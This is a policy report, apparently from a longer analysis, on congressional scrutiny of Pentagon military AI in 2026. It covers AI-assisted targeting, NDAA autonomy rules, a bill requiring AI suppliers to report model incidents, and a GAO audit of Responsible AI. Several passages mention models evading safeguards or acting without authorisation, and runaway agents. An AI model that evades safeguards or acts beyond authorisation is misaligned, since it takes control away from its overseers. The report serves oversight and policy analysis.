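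The senators blamed the mistakes on the administration's priorities, writing that the agencies had put faster adoption and "experimentation" ahead of "effective governance". They criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era directive on AI in national security, and the Pentagon for treating governance requirements as obstacles. They wrote that a "Move Fast and Break Things" approach might be acceptable for social media memes but risked grave miscalculation in military operations.

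The senators' evidence is stronger for the false report about the ship than for Minab. CNN's sources said that AI had helped to produce the report, though the senators wrote in their letter only of a "potential AI-hallucination", meaning a plausible statement that a model has made up. AI's part in Minab remains unproven, and if the cause was an old database, adopting AI more slowly might not have saved the school. This uncertainty is a good reason to investigate, but the senators have drawn their general conclusion before the inspectors have begun.

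The senators accept that AI has a place in intelligence analysis, under strict professional standards and human oversight. In June, Coons and Reed introduced a bill to require human safeguards around military AI, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026). Like Blumenthal, they wanted the military to find out what its systems were doing. Their September letter did not ask the Pentagon to stop using Maven, nor did it ask AI companies to slow down. Investigating past strikes need not delay future strikes, so the danger of falling behind China is hardly a reason to refuse an investigation.

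The three senators were in the minority and could not force Hegseth to cooperate. Democrats won the Senate in the November elections and are set to take control in January 2027, when they should be able to subpoena the records.

### The questions from March and July

More than 120 House Democrats had asked Hegseth some of the same questions in a March letter led by Rep. Sara Jacobs of California, sent the day after the Times reported the preliminary finding about Minab. They asked what part AI played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations in the war, and at what point a person reviewed its work. They also asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it.

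Common Dreams quotes those questions in full. Yes-or-no answers to the last two questions would have settled much of the argument about AI's role. Six months later, three of the best-placed Democrats in the Senate were relying on "public reports" about the same strike, which suggests that the Pentagon had not given Congress a full answer.

On 25 March, Warner and five other senators, including Coons, wrote to six AI suppliers. They asked under what rules the Pentagon could use the companies' models and what controls the companies had if it misused them (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The companies know what their contracts allow but much less about what officers do with a model on a classified network, so their answers could not replace Hegseth's.

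Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, also wanted to see the contracts, in particular the eight for classified networks that the Pentagon had announced on 1 May. In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, Warren (2026) complained that the department had given no details of them except that they allowed all "lawful operational use", despite earlier requests from Congress, including her own letter of 23 March.

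Her July letter asked for the full text of all eight agreements. It also contained some of the most precise questions about targeting that any lawmaker had put to the Pentagon:

- Does the department use AI at any stage of target selection, and if so, which tools?
- How does it check the accuracy of targeting information that AI generates?
- How does it decide what counts as an "appropriate" level of human judgment under Directive 3000.09, and does it plan to change the directive?
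- Does it use AI in any military context without human oversight, or plan to?
- What tests does it run to compare the accuracy of different companies' models for a particular job?

Stanley had already answered part of the first question in May, when he told the House subcommittee that Maven had helped American forces strike their targets in Iran. The second question matters most in a case like Minab. If the Pentagon has a good method of checking, it could outline that method without naming any target or helping an enemy. Warren asked for answers by 20 July, unclassified as far as possible.

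She also questioned how the department judged its own success. Its announcement of the agreements had cited the more than 1.3 million employees who had used AI and the tens of millions of prompts they had written. Those numbers show that the tools are popular but don't measure whether a targeting system is accurate.

Warren also wrote to seven of the companies and urged them to publish their contracts, according to her office's *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026). The seven did not include OpenAI, to which she had already written in March. It is unclear whether Hegseth or the companies replied by her deadline. The contracts would show what the Pentagon may do with each model, but even with the full text, an investigator would need the military's own records to find out whether anyone verified the target in Minab.

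### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

A day before Warren's letter on contracts, she and Rep. Jason Crow, a Colorado Democrat, led another letter to Hegseth about the people whose job is to prevent civilian deaths. The Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian harm from its operations, and Congress has since required it by law to have a policy on civilian harm and run a center of expertise. Crow and Warren (2026) drew on a 13 May report by the Pentagon's inspector general, which gives their complaint a stronger basis than party politics.

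The inspector general first judged that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. He later classed all 11 as "at risk" because the department had stopped making progress. Specialists had left their posts across the department, the center lacked key staff, and the Army had stopped paying for a system to manage data on civilian harm. Crow and Warren also cite press reports that the department had dismantled about 90% of the work.

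These cuts removed people who could have caught the kind of mistake that AI may repeat at high speed, though the cuts were not about AI and most of the plan's work has nothing to do with software. Officials told the inspector general that the losses increase the risk of misidentifying targets, which kills civilians and wastes munitions. If Maven lets a command consider ten times as many targets, the command needs more people who know where the schools and hospitals are, or better data from them, but the Pentagon was losing those people while it added targets.

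Nobody has shown that the missing staff would have prevented the strike in Minab, but the answer to one of Crow and Warren's questions could help to establish it. They asked whether Central Command, which still had no finished policy on civilian harm in February 2025, had completed one before the war in Iran began. They also asked what the department had done with the $11.6 million in this year's funding that Congress intended for civilian protection. They set a deadline of 19 July, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

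The Pentagon had told the inspector general that it was reviewing its policy on civilian harm to reflect the current leadership's priorities. According to Crow and Warren, its review of the center of expertise was six months behind the department's timetable.

The inspector general had also had trouble getting information from the office of Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy. It did not hand over the documents he requested, refused to let his staff observe a meeting of the committee in charge of the plan, and withheld access to the software that tracked the plan's progress. An inspector who met the same resistance over Minab probably could not establish what Maven had recommended, which is why the September request for unrestricted access matters.

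## Limits on military AI in the annual defense bill and a Senate oversight bill

Hegseth did not have to answer the lawmakers' letters, but he would have to obey a statute. In June, three months before the argument over a slowdown, the armed services committees of both chambers put rules for military AI into their drafts of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. In October, two senators proposed a separate bill about the companies that supply the Pentagon's models.

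### Why critics wanted a statute

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and two other advocacy groups raised this with the committees' leaders in a letter of 3 June. They added that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

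Two days later, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. His memorandum of 5 June gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, and told it to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on 15 June that the update would put civilians at greater risk.

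The directive covers weapons, not decision-support software like Maven. A law that only copied it would therefore do little about the targeting software that worried witnesses at the September hearing. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people also disagree about the meaning of "autonomous weapons," the directive's central term.

### The House provision

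Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, and Adam Smith of Washington, its senior Democrat, sponsored the House bill. The committee approved it 44 to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk.

Its main AI provision came from the subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation. It would fill the gap in the directive by requiring the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The guidelines would cover planning an operation, developing targets, choosing a weapon for each target, and recommending an attack.

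Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, who called this a "big change". In conventional planning, he said, many people with different expertise check one another's work. An AI system may consider the same factors, but it is almost impossible to find out how it reached its answer.

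The wording in the magazine's article sets no standard for the guidelines, so the Pentagon would have to adopt a policy on systems like Maven but could write a permissive one. Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in May that the House draft was inadequate for the way AI is changing warfare.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also includes a pilot program on technology for proving that a person authorised a consequential action. The technology could help investigators after a mistaken strike by proving that somebody approved it, but it would not prove that they had looked at the evidence.

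### The Senate committee's rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee went into much more detail. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), most of the committee's text on autonomy and AI comes from the bill that Senators Coons and Reed introduced on 8 June, and the Republican majority accepted it into the base text. Large parts also come from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat. The committee approved the whole NDAA 18 to 9, on 10 June by most accounts.

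Section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) contains the main rules. It applies to lethal autonomous weapons and also to AI that helps people confirm a target, decide to attack it, locate it or work out how to strike it, so it would cover Maven. It would require:

- **Reviews:** The under secretary for research and engineering, or someone else the defense secretary picks, must verify each system before development begins and again before the military fields it. The reviewer checks, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment and that lawyers have examined the system. Each verification is valid for three years.
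- **Design:** As far as practicable, operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it, and take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it.
- **Records:** The system must keep enough data about its targets, its logic and the operator's actions for someone to review an attack afterwards.
- **Testing:** The Pentagon's director of operational testing must make sure that the system works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
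- **Incident reports:** The department must collect failures and near misses in one place, on the model of aviation safety reporting, and let operators report concerns without fear of reprisal.

The records would have been useful after the strike in Minab, where AI's role is still unproven.

The section would also bar the Pentagon from using AI for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, for tracking or targeting people in the United States in ways the Constitution does not permit, or for lethal force by an autonomous weapon without appropriate human judgment. Senator Gillibrand had also proposed banning AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but the committee did not include that ban. The Arms Control Association found the section's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic bills.

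The committee tried to define the disputed phrase by creating two "levels" of human judgment. A weapon belongs in Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life, and in Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. Level 2 systems must pass the full set of tests. Because the levels are based on the weapon's risk, they do not specify what the person must do, such as how long to look at a target or what evidence to check, and the law would be as vague as the directive on this point.

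### Exceptions and escape routes

Section 1647 exempts ten categories. Most are uncontroversial, such as unguided munitions, unarmed platforms, and missiles that home in on a target a person has already chosen. It also exempts weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision. A ship's crew facing 30 incoming missiles cannot approve each shot, and the targets are objects, not people.

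One exemption in the section covers "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that this describes Maven. The argument would probably fail because the section explicitly includes AI used in lethal targeting elsewhere, but Congress could easily remove the doubt before passing the bill.

A clause near the end is more worrying for anyone who wants firm limits. It provides that nothing in the section prevents the rapid development and deployment of AI "in a national security crisis", a military conflict or a war. The clause would therefore apply in a conflict like the war with Iran, when the military selected thousands of targets with AI. A narrow reading would let the Pentagon deploy a new system quickly while still requiring records and supervision, but a broad reading would suspend most of the section during wartime, when it matters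 most. The clause also describes the rules as temporary, lasting until the technology needs less direct oversight.

Enforcement is another weak point. The under secretary who would verify the systems, currently Emil Michael, also oversees the office that spreads AI through the armed forces, so he would be checking products that his own staff want to deploy. The testing director is more independent, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave it with too few testers to carry out the required testing of every covered system.

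Section 1653, a more general rule, would require the defense secretary to issue regulations within 180 days that keep every use of force under an identifiable human chain of command. The military would also have to run exercises that measure automation bias and test whether operators can question or override a system. The September witnesses were worried about these issues, and the exercises would produce evidence about them that the Pentagon has not given Congress.

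### Kelly's provision and his vote against the bill

Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, had told defense officials at a hearing in March that Congress had not set a clear legal framework for AI in lethal operations and that the military needed one before it rapidly fielded more such systems. He introduced the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) on 4 June.

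"Ultimate human responsibility" means that a commander or operator can understand the situation in which a weapon operates, supervise or stop its use of force, and make sure that it complies with the law. The committee took this definition almost word for word from Kelly, along with his design requirements and his central collection of incidents. Both versions qualify the power to stop a weapon with the words "when appropriate given system design", so a manufacturer could argue that a drone built to fly without a radio link does not need a way to be called back.

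Kelly's own bill was stricter in other respects. It would have barred the military from fielding a weapon that picks and attacks targets without supervision until a separate team had tried to jam and deceive it and the testing director had then certified it. The committee gave the final review to the under secretary instead. Kelly also wanted new tests after any significant software update, public testing standards, and an office for preventing civilian harm. The office would have addressed the staff cuts that Crow and Warren complained about in July.

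Kelly then voted against the NDAA. Small Wars Journal reports that he objected to its $1.15 trillion price and to the administration's lack of transparency, which he thought Trump had shown by defying Congress over the war in Iran. "We cannot write them another blank check," he said. Senators vote on the NDAA as a whole, so neither his vote nor the 18–9 result measures support for the AI rules.

### The bill from Banks and Gillibrand

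Most of the criticism in September came from Democrats, but the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026 has a Republican sponsor, Jim Banks, as well as Gillibrand. Vincent (2026) described the bill on 8 October in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. It would give the Pentagon 180 days to write rules under which its largest AI suppliers report on their security and their models' behaviour.

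Companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protect them, and whether anyone has stolen or tampered with them. They would also have to report when a model evades its safeguards or acts without authorisation. The bill sets three deadlines:

- 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights
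- seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model, once the company knows that it is serious
- 90 days at most between statements certifying that earlier information is still accurate

The duties fall mainly on the companies, while the Pentagon writes the rules and receives the reports. The Senate committee had put a very similar section in its NDAA in June. That version would also require the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees within seven days of receiving a warning from a company, so lawmakers would learn of an accident without waiting for a reply to a letter.

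The Pentagon would also issue guidance on reducing the danger from spies and disloyal employees. In the NDAA version, the guidance would identify the jobs that give access to the most sensitive parts of a model and suggest stricter vetting and closer monitoring of the people in them. Companies would have to report how they vet their staff, but following the guidance would be voluntary. A company that reported weak vetting would not have to strengthen it, though the Pentagon might hesitate to renew its contract if it didn't.

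The sponsors gave Vincent different reasons for the bill. Gillibrand said the Pentagon was deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails" and that this could be catastrophic for national security. Banks wanted to stop adversaries from stealing American technology and to keep the country's lead in AI. His reason makes the bill harder for the administration to oppose because it fits the Pentagon's own argument about the AI race. A rival would gain far more by stealing a model than from a short American slowdown.

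The bill would partly answer Blumenthal's complaint that the Pentagon was not assessing the risk of runaway AI. After an accident like the one at Hugging Face, a supplier such as OpenAI would probably have to tell the Pentagon within days, and the department could check whether it was using the same model. But the bill would not make the Pentagon test the agents its own staff build. It also would not answer the senators who wanted to know about targeting failures, which the companies cannot see. It overlaps with Jeffries's demand for a law on AI developers, but it covers only companies that sell to the military and would not slow them down.

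### Arguments over the new rules

Representative Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, did not think AI was deciding on strikes. He said in March that programs like Maven help gather information, but that there is "never a situation where a human's not in the loop" when the military uses a weapon. If he is right, the bans in the Senate text would prohibit something the military does not do.

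But it is not clear how Wittman could know. When asked whether a person always approves strikes, Rogers, his committee's chairman, said that he did not "have that kind of fidelity" and was not looking for such detail. Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted much more information. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reports all three views. Even if Wittman is right about current practice, a statute would keep a later secretary from changing it, and the military would have little trouble obeying a ban on something it never does.

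The advocacy groups think requiring a person in the loop is too weak a test. In their June letter, they wanted a human operator to approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment", rather than rubber-stamp a recommendation. The signers included Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon director of AI policy, according to *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation. That group also cites its own poll, in which 75% of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. Few people would disagree with that in principle, so the poll is little evidence of which rule they would choose. The group later welcomed the Senate draft's reviews and incident reports as important steps, according to Rocco's *Senate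 NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*.

Other supporters of a law have reservations. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal that writing the directive into law was necessary because officials can waive or quietly revise a policy. But he feared that without ways to hold people accountable, the law might preserve "the appearance of human control" while actual control eroded. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, thought that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but worried that Congress might be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improved.

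The closest the administration has come to an objection is Trump's June memorandum, because a legal duty to review each system could be one of the barriers he wanted to remove. The White House cannot easily object to human control itself. On 28 May, Vice President Vance told graduates of the Air Force Academy that decisions over life and death "must be made by humans and not machines." The Pentagon has also said that it does not want to end human oversight of attacks. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon objected to a company setting the conditions, a problem that a law passed by Congress would avoid.

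### A target with 20 seconds to decide

To see how much the texts differ, suppose an AI system recommends a building as a target and an operator has 20 seconds to approve the strike. At that pace, one operator could approve 180 targets in an hour. According to Small Wars Journal, The New Yorker reported that a person needed four clicks to go from identifying a target in Maven to destroying it. Twenty seconds is therefore long enough to operate the software, but it may not be long enough to check the target.

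| Text | Would it allow the strike? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | No minimum time for a person's decision |
| House provision | Yes, unless the new guidelines set a minimum time | The Pentagon must have guidelines for such systems |
| Senate section 1647 | Yes, if the system has passed its reviews | Testing, records and a way to intervene |
| Senate section 1653 | Yes | Exercises that measure automation bias |
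| Kelly's own bill | Probably | "Informed human agency", as far as practicable |
| Banks and Gillibrand's bill | Yes | None, since it does not regulate strikes |
| Advocacy groups' proposal | Only if 20 seconds is enough for real judgment | Enough time and information |

The Senate's ban on lethal force without human judgment would not apply, because it covers only autonomous weapons and here a person approves the target. The system would still need to pass a review, but the reviewer might verify it after watching operators spend ten minutes on each target, and never see a commander later cut that time to 20 seconds. The section requires the military to monitor changes in how people use a system, so a careful official could catch this, but nothing requires that official to treat 20 seconds as too short.

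Section 1653 would also ensure that investigators could identify the person responsible. The process would be fairer if they examined the commander who set the pace as well as the operator who clicked.

Only the advocacy groups' proposal depends on the time available, and it sets no minimum number of seconds. Leaving the number out is reasonable, because 20 seconds may be plenty for an operator who has watched a missile launcher for an hour but far too little for one who has just seen a building for the first time. A fixed minimum would be easier to enforce, but it would have to exempt defence against incoming missiles, when the crew may have less than 20 seconds in total. Congress could instead require the Pentagon to set a minimum for each kind of target, based on how often operators catch errors planted in exercises.

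### Where the bills stood in December

The full House had passed its NDAA by 15 October, while the Senate's version was still the committee's, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong AI guardrails in the final bill. The two chambers have to agree on one text, pass it and send it to Trump. The NDAA does not appear to have become law by 5 December, so negotiators could still drop or weaken any of these provisions.

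Banks and Gillibrand's bill had not become law either. Its best chance is probably the very similar section already in the Senate's NDAA, since Congress has little time to pass a separate bill. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, though Democrats will then control both chambers.

None of these provisions would slow the development of frontier models, which companies could still sell to other customers. Section 1647 even makes it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable. Other parts of the Senate bill would add more models to GenAI.mil and create a military command for robotic and autonomous systems. The Pentagon is already planning a similar Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth had proposed two months before an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it, as Vincent (2026) reported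 on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Some provisions could slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The Senate text would bar the department from signing an AI contract until the supplier had listed the system's models, data and hardware. It would also require biosecurity tests before the department bought certain models. The secretary could waive the tests for urgent national security needs, and the requirement would take effect 18 months after the department issued guidance. For targeting systems, the reviews in section 1647 could conflict with the Pentagon's goal of adopting frontier models within 30 days of release.

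A system counts as verified if it is a "substantially similar variant" of one already verified, so the delay caused by the reviews would depend on how the Pentagon classifies new versions. If it treats each new version of ChatGPT in Maven as a new system, officials would have to repeat the senior review every few months. If it treats each version as a variant of the last, it could install the new model without another senior review, although the testing director could still order tests. The reviews would then hardly slow adoption, but a new model can have faults that the old one did not.

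## The October audit of the Pentagon's responsible-AI work

The defense bills would leave Pentagon officials to carry out most of the new rules on military AI. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Artificial Intelligence*, which reports how far the department had got with guidelines it wrote for itself. The report examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy.

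The Senate Armed Services Committee requested the audit in 2024, in its report on the defense bill for fiscal year 2025. The auditors started work that September, two years before the September 2026 dispute.

### How GAO gathered its evidence

The auditors used records from the chief digital and AI office, which Cameron Stanley runs, and spoke to officials there and elsewhere in the department. They also surveyed ten of the department's components. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Each answered questions about one AI project, and the projects included AI agents and software that recognises targets automatically.

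Officials had counted 378 AI projects across the department by February 2026 and thought the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO warned that the ten cases it audited cannot show how common any problem is. Even if the auditors had chosen the ten at random, an answer given for four of them could apply to anywhere from about 12% to 74% of all projects, at 95% confidence.

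Officials answered the survey between 12 June and 14 August 2025, before GenAI.mil opened, before Hegseth announced his "AI-first" strategy and before the war with Iran. GAO updated its descriptions of the projects until March 2026.

### What the guidelines ask

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The Department of Defense (2021) restated them in a memorandum of 26 May 2021:

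- **Responsible:** people use judgment and care, and remain responsible for what the AI does.
- **Equitable:** the department takes steps to reduce unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand how a system works and can audit its data and methods.
- **Reliable:** each system has defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

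The memorandum added six "tenets" about how the department should organise itself to build such systems. It also created the Responsible AI Working Council, where the armed services and other offices coordinate the work. In 2022 the department turned the tenets into a plan with 64 tasks. Under the plan, each component was expected to report within a year on how its AI systems fail and how it reduces the risks, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022).

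The tenets are only weakly binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, called them "a memo" and "not a department instruction", though she said the department had signalled that its staff should follow them. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes her and describes the survey responses.

### A target-recognition weapon under the six tenets

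NPR gives the answers as totals and does not name the project behind each one. The table therefore uses a hypothetical example, a drone that a component is building with software that recognises enemy vehicles. It roughly matches how the tenets would apply to this drone with what GAO heard about the ten real projects.

| Tenet | What it would ask of the drone program | What GAO heard |
|---|---|---|
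| Governance | People or bodies with a duty to oversee it | Nine components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities |
| Warfighter trust | Training, testing, real-time monitoring, confidence measures and feedback from users | Seven expected continuous monitoring after deployment, and three did not know |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Risk management from design onwards | Six had identified risks in operational use, and four had not |
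| Requirements validation | Responsible use as part of what the drone has to do | Four said that no requirements matched the tenets |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Cooperation with industry, researchers, other agencies and allies | The Air Force said suppliers' models lacked transparency |
| AI workforce | Staff who know the guidelines | Officials wanted more access to such people |

The gap in requirements may matter most because it comes so early in a program. In requirements, the military tells a manufacturer what its product must do. For the drone, one requirement might cap the share of civilian trucks that the software may mistake for missile launchers, and another might make the software show the operator how confident it is. Without them, the manufacturer does not have to build the confidence display, and testers have no error rate at which to fail the drone.

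Monitoring can catch problems that the tests missed. Suppose the drone misidentifies 2% of trucks in desert trials but 10% when the military uses it in snow. Somebody who regularly checks its output will notice the increase, but without those checks, operators will go on trusting the 2% figure.

Czyz said some of the projects were in early stages. That may excuse the three officials who did not know about monitoring, since their teams may not have planned for deployment yet. It is a less convincing excuse for requirements, which a program normally settles before it builds much.

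NPR reports that six teams had identified risks. A careful team should find some, so the four that had identified none are more worrying, unless their projects were too new to assess or could do little harm.

The Marine Corps said that responsible-AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The Air Force complained that suppliers did not reveal enough about their models' data, algorithms or characteristics. Both problems have probably grown since the survey, because the Pentagon has been putting more commercial models on its classified networks.

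### The unfinished plan

In April 2026, nearly four years after the department published the plan, 29 of its 64 tasks were incomplete. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the department's targets of finishing 56% of the tasks (36) by fiscal year 2024, 76% (49) by 2025 and 84% (54) by 2026.

The department had finished 35 tasks, still one short of its first target about a year and a half after the fiscal year set for that target ended. To reach the third target by the end of September 2026, it would have had to finish 19 more in about five months.

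Hegseth does not deserve all the blame. Unless officials had reopened finished tasks, the plan was already behind schedule in September 2024, under President Biden. The count is also a poor measure of how much work remains, because one task may be a short memo and another a new way of testing weapons. Some of the 29 tasks may serve aims that Hegseth has dropped, such as equity.

According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO also found that Stanley's office tracked the plan's tasks but had no measure of whether programs were putting Responsible AI into practice. The department could therefore have finished the plan without knowing whether its AI was becoming more trustworthy.

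### The council and the empty posts

The working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risks. Both are safety work of a kind, so a shortage of staff seems a likelier cause of the lapse than indifference.

Officials in four components told GAO that collaboration could have eased problems they had in those months. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan. The Air Force struggled to learn what other components were doing while it built its own oversight structure. The survey took place almost entirely within this gap, so some answers may describe an unusually bad time.

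The council has since started meeting again, but it has no charter defining roles or how often it should meet. GAO warned that the council could lapse again.

The Responsible AI Division, part of Stanley's digital and AI office, supports responsible-AI work across the department. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the division, including an AI ethicist, and by February 2026 it had filled three. Officials told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring. The office had reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department made it report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead.

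Dividing 378 projects among three people gives each 126, compared with about 38 each for a full staff of ten. The ratio exaggerates the burden because the plan leaves most of the work to the components, but the officials who wanted more expert help were in those components.

The staffing figure is also seven months older than the September dispute. It shows how few people the division had before the company heads called for a slowdown, but not whether the call changed anything.

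### The recommendations and the Pentagon's reply

GAO made two recommendations to the defense secretary, and the Pentagon agreed with both in an email:

1. Stanley's office should give the council a charter that sets out its roles, its responsibilities and how often it meets.
2. The office should address the Responsible AI Division's workforce needs.

A GAO representative told NPR that the department had carried out neither recommendation by 22 October. The Pentagon did not respond when NPR asked when it would do so. Eight days is too short to judge the department, and GAO set no deadline.

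A charter needs hardly any money or staff. The second recommendation is harder to carry out, and the Pentagon agreed to it even though its officials predicted that the division would not fill its vacancies. The department might satisfy GAO without hiring, for example by training more people in the components.

The Pentagon's record on earlier GAO audits is mixed. After a 2022 audit, the department added principles from GAO's accountability framework to its AI strategy, and GAO accepted that this met one of its recommendations. In December 2023, GAO recommended a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The Pentagon only partly agreed, and in August 2024 it sent a plan that depended on extra funding. By September 2025 it had provided nothing further. These are only two cases, but the department seems to find revising a document easier than defining and identifying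 its AI workforce.

GAO therefore also suggested that Congress consider directing the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. Such a law would address the department's own capacity, which the October Senate bill on AI suppliers largely omits.

### What the audit adds to Blumenthal's charge

The audit supports a milder version of Senator Blumenthal's charge that the Pentagon had neglected to assess the risks of AI. The department recognized the danger as early as 2020, when it adopted the principle that AI must be "governable", which covers systems that behave in unintended ways. It later fell behind on its plan to apply the principle and left most of the posts in the office responsible empty. But six of the ten teams had identified operational risks.

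The audit provides much less evidence about runaway AI agents, the danger he seemed to have in mind. Pentagon staff built their 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil after the survey closed. GAO's numbers also measure staffing, plans and adherence to guidelines, and none come from testing whether a system stops when told to. A program's paperwork and adherence to the tenets don't establish whether its agents are safe.

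The Pentagon's operational test office could supply some of the missing evidence, but Hegseth has cut it. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the 2025 cut removed more than half of the office. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by that September, well below the earlier level. In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would make the armed forces more lethal, ready and efficient.

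The findings are not an argument for slowing the development of frontier models. A one-year delay in Anthropic's and OpenAI's next models would not give the council a charter or fill the division's vacancies. It would make military AI safer only if the department used the time to hire people and test systems.

### Whether oversight can grow while adoption continues

Pentagon officials treat oversight as a way to adopt AI faster. According to the 2022 plan, people hesitate to use systems they do not trust, so work that earns their trust speeds adoption. Officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division's job was to accelerate adoption through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, while simplifying rules.

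They also said that policy staff take part in interagency "sandboxes", comparing AI projects with existing policy to find gaps and safety problems, and that another branch plans to collect lessons from across the department. The components had already appointed people to lead their responsible-AI work, one of the first tasks in the plan they finished.

This is a reasonable way to oversee a new technology, because officials write better rules once they have seen how people use it. But oversight then has to grow with use. The department's use of generative AI has soared since the start of Trump's second term, yet most of the division's posts were still vacant in February.

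In his January speech at SpaceX, Hegseth went further than his officials. He said it was unacceptable for staffing and committee cycles to take months or years, and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning a poor match between what an AI system does and what people intend. That argument could justify fielding a system before its oversight is complete, but it is a weak reason not to carry out GAO's recommendations, since the Pentagon could write a charter and fill seven posts without delaying any weapon.
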